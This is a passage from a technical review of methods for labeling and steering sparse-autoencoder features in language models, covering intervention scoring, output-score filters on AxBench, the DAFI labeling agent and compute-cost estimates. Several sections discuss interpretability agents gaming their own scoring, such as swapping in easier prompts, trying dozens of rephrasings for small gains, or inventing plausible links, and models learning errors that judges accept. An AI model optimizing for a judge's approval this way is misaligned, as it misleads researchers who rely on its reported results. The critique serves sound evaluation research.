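S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

The scorer, Llama-3.1-8B, reads a passage followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and p is the probability it gives to the label as the missing words. If "reputation" has a probability of 0.1% after a normal passage and 1% after a steered one, the difference in log probability is log 10, or about 2.3. Because the score compares the same label under both conditions, a label doesn't score higher just for being a common word. If the scorer's probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule implies that the score also equals how much the label helps to predict the steered text, minus how much it helps to predict the normal text.

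Any feature is easy to label if it is steered strongly enough, because the model then writes the same few tokens every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same average KL divergence, using a binary search to adjust each feature's steering strength until the divergence is within 10% of the target.

The three-set matching test in the 2025 comparison used fixed openings such as "I think", whereas intervention scoring uses text that activates the feature. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues sampled 40 activating passages, cut each off at the first token where the feature fired, and amplified the feature from that point while the model wrote up to eight more tokens. To keep the test from being circular, the explainer labeled the feature from the tokens that gained the most probability on 10 of the passages, and the scorer tested the label on the other 30.

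In layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, SAE features had higher intervention scores than features from an untrained SAE, and real labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features. Scores also rose in later layers. Features whose input-based labels did poorly on fuzzing had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One feature in this layer promoted words about reputation, but its input-based label scored only 0.6 on detection, where random labels score about 0.5.

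Each feature had one label for its input and another for its output, and a separate score tested each label. The negative relation between these scores suggests that features with simple triggers tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe. It doesn't measure how well an input-based label predicts steering. The relation was weak or absent in early layers, where all intervention scores were low, and in layer 41.

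### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues wanted to predict which features would steer well, without labeling them. They first project a feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens, here called L.

The input score measures whether the feature fires on those same tokens. From each of 20 to 100 activating sentences, the researchers take the token with the highest activation. The score is the share of these tokens that are in L:

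S_in = (top activating tokens that are in L) / (all top activating tokens)

With 37 matches in 45 sentences, the score would be 0.82.

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce a token from L. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from L in its next-token prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

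P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

The steering factor is 10. Without steering, P is usually near zero on a neutral prompt, so one steered run per feature is enough.

The rank has little effect on the output score. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000th reduces a token's contribution by only 0.4%. The score is therefore roughly the probability of the single most likely projected token under strong steering. A feature that forces one word will score high, while a feature that slightly promotes hundreds of related words, or changes the tone, can score near zero.

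### Where each kind of feature appears

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. The high input scores in early layers may be partly due to Gemma-2's shared matrix for input and output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, an early feature could respond to one word and still have a low input score.

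One layer 8 feature has forms of "primary" as its top projected tokens. Its input score is 0.822, and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at a low strength had no effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At a medium strength, the model wrote that she saw a teacher. Arad and colleagues also count this as no effect, although it might be a faint trace of "primary school". At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

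The researchers also give a layer 13 feature for "machines", with an input score of 0.778 and an output score of zero, as an example of steering without a visible effect. But they show text generated with it at a steering factor of only 0.2, the weakest of the 12 they tried, so the "primary" feature is better evidence that some features don't steer toward their projected tokens at any strength.

A few features score high on both measures, but they tend to promote what comes after their top token. Amplifying a feature whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over. The feature's output score is high because "lenses" is further down its projected list. It would be a poor choice for making the model write about contacting people.

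### How much filtering improved steering in 2025

In their first test, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many tokens from L appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. The filter also helped when they considered only later layers, where the average was about 0.8 before filtering. But the output score and this test both use the same 20 tokens, so the result mainly shows that if a feature forces these tokens on one prompt, it also does so on others.

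The second test is more independent. It uses *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods in which the model must follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. A judge rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a response that only repeats "hair" scores little or nothing.

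Arad and colleagues tested features from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concept-feature pairs per layer. The table compares their results with scores published in AxBench. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from examples of the concept, and LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
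| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Published: SAE, no filter | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Published: ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Published: LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Published: prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports that filtering improved scores two- to threefold, but this compares the filtered features with the published SAE scores. The researchers' own unfiltered run already scored better than the published results. Compared with that run, the strictest filter improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

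Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's. Another possible reason is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings and then averages the results, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean. The second method never gives a lower score than the first, and it can give a higher one. For example, if one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 by the first method. By the second, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which give a score of 1.2.

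Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the score of 0.546 covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the published scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover the full set. The remaining features may be competitive on their own concepts, but the filter doesn't help someone who needs one of the removed concepts.

### The 2026 re-test

Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in September 2026 by measuring steering at every level of coverage, the share of pairs that a filter keeps. They compared two filters on 500 pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. One filter ranked the pairs by output score. For the other, a language model judged whether each feature was likely to steer well, using descriptions and scores from DAFI, their agent for describing both what triggers a feature and what the feature does. Both filters selected from the same generated texts, so only the choice of features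 differed.

The area under the score-coverage curve summarizes how good a ranking is. Suppose four features have steering scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. If a filter ranks them in that order, the average score is 0.4 when it keeps one feature, 0.3 for two, 0.2 for three and 0.15 for all four. With the reverse order, the averages are 0, 0, 0.07 and 0.15. Choosing at random gives 0.15 on average, however many features are kept. The area is therefore larger than for random choice if the ranking is useful and smaller if it is misleading.

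DAFI's filter had an area 30.5% larger than the output-score filter's and 23.2% larger than with no filter. If the area with no filter is 1, DAFI's is 1.232, and the output-score filter's is

1.232 / 1.305 ≈ 0.94

The output-score filter averaged roughly 0.132 across coverage levels, about 6% below the average of 0.140 without a filter. The other filter averaged roughly 0.172. The output-score filter's loss of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 2 could easily be noise, so the safest reading is that the output score didn't help in this setup.

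### Why the results conflict

Liu and colleagues compare their protocol with the one from 2025:

| | Arad and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-2B |
| How they chose the steering strength | Most projected tokens relative to perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is) | Highest score from the judge |
| Largest steering factor | 100 | 10 |
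| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Instructions | Matched to text, math or code | One general set |
| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |

They conclude that they can't isolate a single cause, and that their result doesn't disprove the 2025 result. The choice of strength clearly matters, since the average unfiltered score fell from 0.140 to 0.105 when they applied the 2025 rule to their own model. Some of that drop is automatic, because the other rule picks the strength using the same kind of rating that determines the final score.

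They also found that scores on the 2B model declined at steering factors above 2, and that the text was mostly repetitive at factors of 3 or more. The output score uses a factor of 10. If the factors are comparable, it measures the 2B model well beyond the range where steering is useful, and may favor features that make the model repeat a word. Measuring the output score at a fixed KL divergence, as in intervention scoring, might avoid this.

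Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found that the output-score filter did help on Gemma-2-2B. They also used GPT-4o mini as the judge and chose the strength by its ratings. However, they trained their own SAEs and steered in layer 12 instead of layer 20. Comparing the three studies by depth suggests a possible reason for the conflict:

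| Study and model | Layer | Position in the model | Change with the output-score filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues, 9B | 20 of 42 | About halfway | +86% |
| Wang and colleagues, 9B | 20 of 42 | About halfway | +80% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2B | 12 of 26 | About halfway | +75% |
| Arad and colleagues, 9B | 31 of 42 | About three-quarters | +21% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2B | 20 of 26 | About three-quarters | −6% |

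Halfway through the model, most features have output scores near zero, so a filter can improve the average just by removing features that do nothing. Three-quarters of the way through, many more features affect the output, and it matters more whether they produce the right concept in readable text, which the output score doesn't measure. This explanation is tentative, because the first four rows use small, highly ranked groups of features and the last row averages over every level of coverage. But the two layers that Arad and colleagues tested under the same protocol show the same pattern.

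### Strong effects and correct labels

The output score also doesn't measure whether a feature promotes the concept the user wants. The concepts in AxBench come from Neuronpedia labels, most of which describe the text that activates a feature. The "competitive business" feature that promotes words about war could have a high output score, but a judge looking for its labeled concept would give it a zero. The language model that applied DAFI's filter could compare the concept with a description of the feature's effects, which may account for much of DAFI's lead.

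Wang and colleagues proposed a filter that uses even less information about the concept. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the log probability of the model's most likely next token, whatever that token is. Features selected this way scored 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.233 for the output-score filter and 0.133 for no filter. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.289, 0.255 and 0.142. But the researchers tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which would raise the score even if the ranking were random, so the reported gain over the output-score filter is probably too high.

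A good ranking still matters when steering with several features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested existing selection methods on three tasks and found that none gave consistently better results as more top-ranked features were added. Beyond some point, features that had little effect or were harmful outweighed the useful ones.

Better input-based labels are another option. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled features by matching their activations to users' tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature would be labeled "baseball", for example, if it was active on an unusually large share of the tokens in posts with that tag. They discarded features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered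 about as well as LoRA.

When they left out the output-score step, performance fell only modestly. The features they selected without it also steered better than random features when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia labels. This is evidence against Arad and colleagues' claim that activations have little predictive power for steering. Activating text can identify useful steering features if the label fits the text closely, at least for common subjects with simple names.

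The method doesn't show that input evidence is enough to choose a steering feature for an arbitrary concept. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts, and tuned the strength separately for every feature. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with Neuronpedia's, so part of the improvement probably came from concepts that were easier for the model to include.

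## An agent that describes both what triggers a feature and what it does

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined evidence about a feature's trigger and its effect, they put it into one description and didn't test whether the two were connected. Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI), which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, describes the trigger, the effect and the connection separately, and scores each description. DAFI is an agent, meaning a language model (here DeepSeek-V4-Pro) that chooses experiments, runs them with software tools and revises its answers based on the results.

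### Three hypotheses

DAFI writes three short hypotheses about each feature. The paper illustrates them with a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely":

- The **input hypothesis** describes what activates the feature: words about cats.
- The **output hypothesis** describes what amplifying the feature promotes: affectionate words.
- The **functional hypothesis** describes the link: mentions of cats make the model favor affectionate language.

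The input hypothesis passes if at least 80% of matching prompts activate the feature and at least 80% of near misses don't. The output hypothesis passes with a token-coverage score of at least 0.5. For the functional hypothesis, a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the link, and the hypothesis passes with a rating of at least 4. A feature that meets all these requirements counts as a joint pass.

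### Scoring, diagnosis and repair

DAFI first gets text that activates the feature, either from stored examples or from the short-context token probing described earlier. It then chooses up to five prompts in which the feature fires and, by default, amplifies the feature at the token where it fires most strongly. It records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. For the feature that brings war into business text, DAFI would measure the effect in sentences about business competition, where phrases such as "trade war" are likely, whereas TokenChange would measure it in random text.

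After scoring the first set of hypotheses, the agent looks for the cause of any failure and tries the smallest repair that the evidence supports:

| Problem | Likely cause | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching prompts don't activate the feature | The prompts don't contain the real trigger | Narrow the hypothesis to the observed tokens and write new prompts |
| Near misses activate the feature | The input hypothesis is too broad | State what it excludes and write harder near misses |
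| Low token-coverage score | The output hypothesis misses promoted tokens or covers suppressed ones | Record more tokens, replace the steering prompts or change the hypothesis's scope |
| Low rating for the link | The link is wrong or lacks evidence | Rewrite the link, or steer in a new context, at a new position or at a new strength |

The agent reruns only the steps that a repair affects. It runs for up to ten rounds, stops early if every test passes or its repairs stop helping, and keeps the hypotheses from the best round. In the main experiment it averaged 2.92 rounds per feature, and only 8 of 250 features reached the limit.

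DAFI's first hypotheses about one layer 18 feature failed all the tests because they mixed the word "added" with words about supplements. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed them to words for adding something, in several languages, and excluded related ideas such as "extra". The final version scored 0.934 on token coverage.

DAFI also saves successful repairs as "skills", written advice that it consults for later features. Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on 50 features with and without skills saved from 120 other features. The skills raised the share of joint passes from 58% to 92% and reduced the average number of rounds from 4.00 to 2.42.

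### The token-coverage score

Let T⁺ be the recorded tokens that rose, T⁻ the recorded tokens that fell, and Δ(t) the change in token t's logit. A judge sets a_t to 1 if the output hypothesis covers token t and to 0 if it doesn't. The score is

S = [Σ_{t in T⁺} a_t Δ(t) − Σ_{t in T⁻} a_t |Δ(t)|] / Σ_{t in T⁺} Δ(t)

The first sum rewards a label for covering promoted tokens, and the second penalizes it for covering suppressed ones. Suppose amplifying the cat feature changes six logits, and a judge compares two labels:

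| Token | Change in logit | Covered by "affectionate words"? | Covered by "adjectives"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cute | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| lovely | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| fluffy | +2 | No | Yes |
| purring | +1 | No | No |
| fierce | −3 | No | Yes |
| wild | −2 | No | Yes |

The increases add up to 10 points. "Affectionate words" covers 7 of those points and none of the decreases, so it scores 0.7. "Adjectives" covers 9, but it also covers 5 points of decreases, so it scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and fails.

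The first version of the score used only the ten tokens that rose most and measured how much of that list a label covered. It had no penalty, so "adjectives" would have scored highest, and a label as vague as "common English words" could score highly even if the tokens had nothing else in common. The second version used 30 tokens and added the penalty. The third also adjusts the steering strength for each feature, because logit changes vary in size between features and layers.

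The penalty discourages a vague label only if the label covers suppressed tokens, and these often have no common theme. For example, on the Neuronpedia page for a layer 24 masonry feature, the ten highest projected tokens are "stone", "bricks", "mortar" and similar words, with scores totaling 9.66. The ten lowest are mostly fragments of computer code and foreign words. The label "physical objects" would cover all the high tokens but perhaps only two of the low ones, "amigurumi" (crocheted toys) and "bulu" (Indonesian for fur or feathers), whose scores total −1.00, so the label would score about 0.9. These are projected scores, not measured changes, but the two should be similar because only one layer comes after this feature.

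### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with TokenChange on 100 of them. The table gives mean token-coverage scores and the number of joint passes among the 50 features from each layer.

| Layer | TokenChange, 100 features | DAFI final, 100 features | DAFI first attempt, 250 features | DAFI final, 250 features | Joint passes, first attempt → final |
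|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 63.7% | 23.0% | 68.2% | 5 → 42 |
| 6 | 27.0% | 65.1% | 31.3% | 71.4% | 3 → 37 |
| 12 | 19.4% | 61.7% | 27.6% | 66.4% | 3 → 37 |
| 18 | 35.5% | 69.6% | 33.8% | 71.9% | 2 → 39 |
| 24 | 46.1% | 73.3% | 46.8% | 69.7% | 7 → 45 |
| All | 27.8% | 66.7% | 32.5% | 69.5% | 20 → 200 |

TokenChange does worst in layer 0 and best in layer 24, while DAFI's final scores barely depend on depth. An early feature's effect passes through many later layers, so it may depend more on the surrounding text, which would lower the scores of a method that uses random prompts.

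The tenfold rise in joint passes depends partly on the pass mark for token coverage, which was 0.5. Of the 200 features that passed after refinement, 43 had token-coverage scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while lowering the mark to 0.4 would add only two more. On the first attempt, the corresponding numbers were nine and eight. We would expect this cluster just above the pass mark if the agent revises a label until it passes and then stops. Even with a pass mark of 0.6, though, refinement would have raised the number of joint passes from 11 to 157.

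DAFI's closest competitor at describing triggers is *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent that proposes several explanations of what activates a feature, tests each one on new text, and then accepts, rejects or refines it. DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with SAGE's 78.3%. The gap was 7 points on prompts that should activate the feature and 18 points on near misses. DAFI's loop repairs labels specifically to exclude near misses, so part of its lead comes from targeting what the test measures.

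### Transfer to Qwen3

Liu and colleagues also ran DAFI on 100 features of Qwen3-1.7B, with and without the skills it had learned on Gemma. The skills raised the mean token-coverage score from 41.7% to 49.0%, the input score from 75.3% to 80.5%, and the rating for the link from 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5. Token coverage rose most at layer 7, from 17.6% to 32.7%.

The skills are therefore not just facts about Gemma's features. But both experiments used the same scoring rules, so some of the skills may be about how to satisfy those rules. DAFI also did considerably worse on Qwen3 than on Gemma. Even with the skills, its mean token-coverage score was just below the pass mark, and its mean rating for the link was well below the required 4.

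### A second judge and two human raters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the hypotheses and scored them. This could skew the scores because language models can systematically favor or disfavor their own output, a problem that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference bias. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6-Sol rescore the final hypotheses from the same evidence, without access to the original scores. For token coverage, the two models agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail judgments, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.81. For the link, they agreed on 80.4% of pass-or-fail judgments.

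These results make it unlikely that DeepSeek's scores merely reflect a preference for its own writing. But a second judge can't correct every error that arises when a model optimizes for a judge's approval. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds that when a model learns to make mistakes that one judge accepts, judges from other model families can also accept them. Those judges had no reference answer, whereas DAFI's judges had a list of measured logit changes to check against. But both of DAFI's judges had the same list, so their agreement can't show whether the list was representative.

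Two human raters, both among the paper's authors, assessed 40 features without knowing the automatic scores or each other's answers. Their ratings of the link's plausibility had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with DAFI's, and they agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions on 38 and 37 of the features. This agreement supports DAFI's ratings of the link, but a plausible link isn't necessarily true. The raters assessed explanations of existing evidence and didn't use them to predict what the features would do on new text.

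### Equivalent, Shift and Break

Of the 250 features, 215 passed both the input test and the output test. A language model sorted these by how each one's trigger related to its effect, and Liu and colleagues reviewed its choices.

| Class | Relation | Share | Example trigger | Example effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
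| Shift | Different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break | No supported link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British usage, such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

Shift and Break together make up 70.7% of these features, so for most of them the trigger and the effect are different concepts. In the 2025 classification of labels, 41% of pairs were similar, but that classification used projection to find the effect.

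The choice of method can change a feature's class. According to Neuronpedia, the ten highest projected tokens for the tourism feature are all forms of "tourist" and "tourism", so projection would class it as Equivalent. It becomes a Shift only when DAFI amplifies it in text about tourism, where destination names are natural continuations. Liu and Deng found that in Gemma-2, the vectors a feature reads and writes tend to point in similar directions, so projection often returns the trigger. Both methods class the masonry feature as Equivalent.

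The two raters also disagreed about the classes, choosing the same one for only 28 of the 40 features (70%). The exact figure of 63.7% therefore means little. The boundary between Shift and Break seems especially uncertain. One layer 0 feature fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". DAFI's explanation is that isolation evokes negative feelings, and the feature counts as a Shift, but a skeptical rater could reasonably call it a Break.

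DAFI's procedure probably also reduces the number of Breaks. About 15 features were Breaks, the same number that passed the input and output tests but failed the test of the link. They are probably the same features, since the model that sorted them was given DAFI's rating for the link. Whenever a link fails, the agent tries to rewrite it or find new evidence for it, so a feature remains a Break only if the agent can't find a link that satisfies the judge. Language models are good at connecting almost any two ideas, so some of the Shifts may really be Breaks for which the agent invented a plausible link.

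### How much of the lead comes from the test

DAFI's lead of 38.9 points over TokenChange partly reflects a difference in the text used: TokenChange used random prompts, while the scoring used text that triggers the feature. Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effects often vary with context, so a TokenChange label could be right about random text and still score poorly here. DAFI wrote its labels from the same kind of evidence that it was scored on.

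However, this mismatch may not explain much of the gap. DAFI's first attempts also came from triggering text, and they scored only about 5 points higher than TokenChange, with nearly equal scores in layers 18 and 24. The samples differ, since the first attempts cover all 250 features and TokenChange covers 100 of them, but most of DAFI's lead appeared during refinement.

Refinement raised the average score on the 250 features by 37 points. Some of this gain could be luck, because the agent keeps its best round. If scores varied randomly between rounds, the best of three or four would be about one standard deviation above the average. For luck alone to explain the gain, that standard deviation would have to be nearly 40 points.

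A more serious concern is that the agent can change the evidence on which it is scored. Suppose the first prompts about cats mention food, vets and affection, so the promoted tokens are mixed and the label "affectionate words" covers only 40% of the increase. If the agent replaces them with prompts about lovable kittens, the same label might cover 80% simply because the test has become easier. Such a change is sometimes justified, because the first prompts may have been poor examples of what triggers the feature. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from new prompts.

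How an agent is scored can strongly shape its results. Parkhamchuk and Payne built another agent that could steer features and test its own explanations, but it rarely used steering because descriptions of a feature's output didn't improve its detection and fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tried 45 rephrasings of an explanation to gain 2 percentage points. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than the agent. Explanations written by human experts, which accounted for edge cases and output effects, scored far lower than the automatic ones.

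*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared each feature's initial label with up to four refined versions, using the same seven measures that had guided the refinement. A refined version ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five labels were equally good, one of the four refined versions would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

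DAFI's improvement is much too large to dismiss this way, but access to the score seems to matter more than DAFI's design. Liu and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the same tests and up to ten rounds on 25 features. With no limit on tokens, Claude Code achieved 19 joint passes and a token-coverage score of 54.8%, about twice TokenChange's.

### What a fairer comparison would need

The simplest improvement would be to set aside some triggering contexts before labeling starts. Neither DAFI nor TokenChange would have access to them, and the agent couldn't replace them. Both methods would then have to predict logit changes on new text, much as intervention scoring tests labels on passages the explainer hasn't seen. Scoring the labels on random prompts as well would show whether DAFI's labels hold where the feature doesn't normally fire, which matters for steering.

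TokenChange should also get the same kind of evidence as DAFI, namely logit changes from triggering text, with promoted and suppressed tokens in separate lists. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues ran a control of this type in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Their agent designed its own experiments to explain the parts of a model involved in a task, while a second system received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. The two performed about equally well. If a one-pass label from triggering text performed nearly as well as DAFI's on new contexts, the agent's extra rounds would be hard to justify.

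To test whether DAFI's revisions help more than repeated attempts would, researchers could have the explainer write as many TokenChange labels as DAFI has rounds and keep the one that scores best on the original contexts. Labels shuffled between features would provide a baseline, since a vague label can score some points for almost any list of tokens.

The comparison should also include a test that DAFI didn't use for refinement. DAFI's success at choosing steering features on AxBench is some evidence of this kind, although the filter used DAFI's scores as well as its descriptions. The output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues would test the descriptions alone, though it resembles TokenChange and so might favor that method somewhat. If DAFI's descriptions still did best, that would be much stronger evidence that they describe the feature and not just the contexts the agent chose.

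## Costs and errors of the methods compared

VocabProj takes two to three orders of magnitude less computation than MaxAct, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated. They gave the same estimate for TokenChange, but it takes less computation than MaxAct only when a researcher wants labels for fewer than about 3,000 features. For large numbers of features, the explainer usually takes more computation than any of the three ways of collecting evidence.

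### Reconstructing the published estimates

Gathering the evidence for every MLP neuron in Gemma-2-2B takes an estimated 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for MaxAct, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ for TokenChange. The paper doesn't itemize these totals, but readers can check them using its settings and the model's dimensions.

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on the model, gives 26 layers, a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide and a feedforward dimension of 18,432. The feedforward figure counts every neuron twice, because two input matrices jointly determine each neuron's activation. Each layer therefore has 9,216 neurons, the figure in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), and the model has 239,616. With 9,216 neurons per layer, the parameters outside the embedding add up to exactly the 2,024,517,888 that *Gemma 2* reports.

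**VocabProj** multiplies each neuron's direction by the unembedding. With one multiplication and one addition per entry, the total is

239,616 × 2 × 2,304 × 256,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴

which matches the published figure. The same formula matches the published figure for Gemma-2-9B, but for the 27B model it gives 4.0 × 10¹⁵, twice the published 2 × 10¹⁵.

**MaxAct** runs 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens through the model, or 3.2 million tokens. Gur-Arieh's team assumed 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding. For this model, 6N is about 1.2 × 10¹⁰, and the published total for the scan is 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations.

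**TokenChange** runs 1,024 tokens with a feature clamped, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations by the same rule. The published total for all 239,616 neurons is only eight times that, or enough for about 8,192 tokens. One normal pass and one clamped pass over 32 prompts of 128 tokens would account for this total. The published totals for the two larger models are consistent with the same explanation.

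The published figure therefore can't include a separate run for each neuron, and TokenChange needs one, because clamping several neurons together would mix their effects. With one run each, the total is

239,616 × 1.24 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁸

or about 77 times the cost of MaxAct. This corrected total doesn't appear in the paper.

### Shared costs and costs per feature

A corpus scan serves every feature at once, because a single pass through the model produces the activations of all its neurons. Steering changes the computation itself, so each feature needs its own pass. If a scan covers T tokens and a clamped run covers t tokens, labeling n features takes T tokens with MaxAct and t(n + 1) with TokenChange, where the extra run is the normal one that all features share. The two are equal when

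n = T/t − 1 = 3,200,000/1,024 − 1 = 3,124

The break-even point is about 4,600 features for a scan of 4.72 million tokens, the size Liu and colleagues report for Neuronpedia's scan. Finding 20 examples of a feature that fires once in ten million tokens would take a scan of 200 million tokens, which would raise the break-even point to about 195,000 features.

The break-even point doesn't depend on the 6N rule, because the number of operations per token cancels out of the calculation, but the comparison with VocabProj does. The factor of 6 is a standard estimate for training, which includes a backward pass. Running a model takes only about 2N operations per token, so the scan would take 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and VocabProj's advantage over MaxAct would fall from about 140-fold to about 46-fold.

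Clamping a feature doesn't affect earlier layers, so a researcher can store the residual stream from the normal run and restart from the feature's layer, which skips half the layers on average. But TokenChange needs the logits at every position, which MaxAct doesn't. Together, these two factors move the break-even point slightly, to about 4,000 features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect every method to need about ten times as much compute for SAE features as for neurons. The increase should be smaller for MaxAct. SAEs with about 65,000 features at each layer have seven times as many features as the model has neurons, so VocabProj and TokenChange would need seven times as much compute. MaxAct would still need only one pass through the model plus the SAE encoders, and together these would take about three times as much compute as the neuron scan.

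Neuronpedia publishes activation data for many SAEs. For these SAEs, MaxAct doesn't require a new scan, so it needs less new computation than TokenChange, even for a single feature.

Short-context token probing makes one pass over the vocabulary for all features, then runs follow-up scans for the single features that need them. Based on the average number of follow-up tokens that Liu and colleagues measured, probing processes fewer tokens than Neuronpedia's scan for up to about 50 features. That average is rough because only five of the 100 features needed follow-up scans.

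### Steered text, injected directions and weight-only methods

The compute needed to label a feature from steered text depends on how much text the model writes. The 2025 output test generates 12 texts of up to 25 tokens per feature, or at most 300 tokens, which is less than a third of a TokenChange run. Danilov and colleagues generated 72 steered texts per feature. At an assumed 100 tokens each, that is 7,200 tokens, or seven TokenChange runs, and labeling more than about 440 features this way would take more compute than MaxAct's scan. Generation is also slower per token, because the model has to write tokens one after another, while TokenChange can process a whole prompt at once.

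When a model names an injected feature, most of the computation goes into finding a good scale. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 32 scales per feature, which comes to 1,600 tokens if the prompt and answer together take 50. A model trained for the task, such as SAEVerbalizer, needs only one scale, but training it takes thousands of labels from another method. Neither approach needs a separate explainer.

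A method that uses only the weights can also require a lot of computation. Avrahamy and colleagues look for several meanings in one neuron by rotating its weight vector until the projected scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far above or below the rest. They repeat the search 50 times per vector. Each step needs a projection and its gradient, or about 3.5 × 10⁹ operations. If a search takes 100 steps, all 50 require about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations, more than a TokenChange run. An explainer must then label each direction, and in their experiments it also used activating examples from a scan of 2 million tokens.

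### The explainer's share

None of these totals include the explainer. An explainer with 70 billion parameters, like the Llama model that Paulo and colleagues used, would take two operations per parameter for each token it reads. If it read 959 tokens per feature, the average for the shorter MaxAct prompt that Lee and colleagues tested, labeling all 239,616 neurons would take 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 2,500 times as many as the scan.

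An Nvidia A100, one of the two types of GPU that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, can do about 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. At that rate, VocabProj's projections would take three seconds, MaxAct's scan would take about two minutes, and running TokenChange separately for every neuron would take nearly three hours. The explainer would need the same computing power for almost four days.

Switching from MaxAct to VocabProj therefore saves much less overall than the published estimates suggest. VocabProj's 100 tokens and its instructions total perhaps 350 tokens, so the whole process would cost about a third as much as MaxAct. The cost of the scan would approach that of the explainer only at about 8 billion tokens, and a scan that large matters mainly for rare features.

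The next table uses the 6N rule, so its totals are comparable with the published ones. Dividing them by three gives a better estimate of the actual compute for every method except VocabProj, which doesn't run the model. The token counts for steered text, injected directions and VocabProj's explainer are estimates based on the assumptions above.

| Method | Tokens run through the studied model | Operations for all 239,616 neurons | Explainer tokens per feature |
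|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 3.2 million, shared by all features | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | About 1,000 |
| VocabProj | None | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | About 350 |
| TokenChange | 1,024 per feature | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4,840 |
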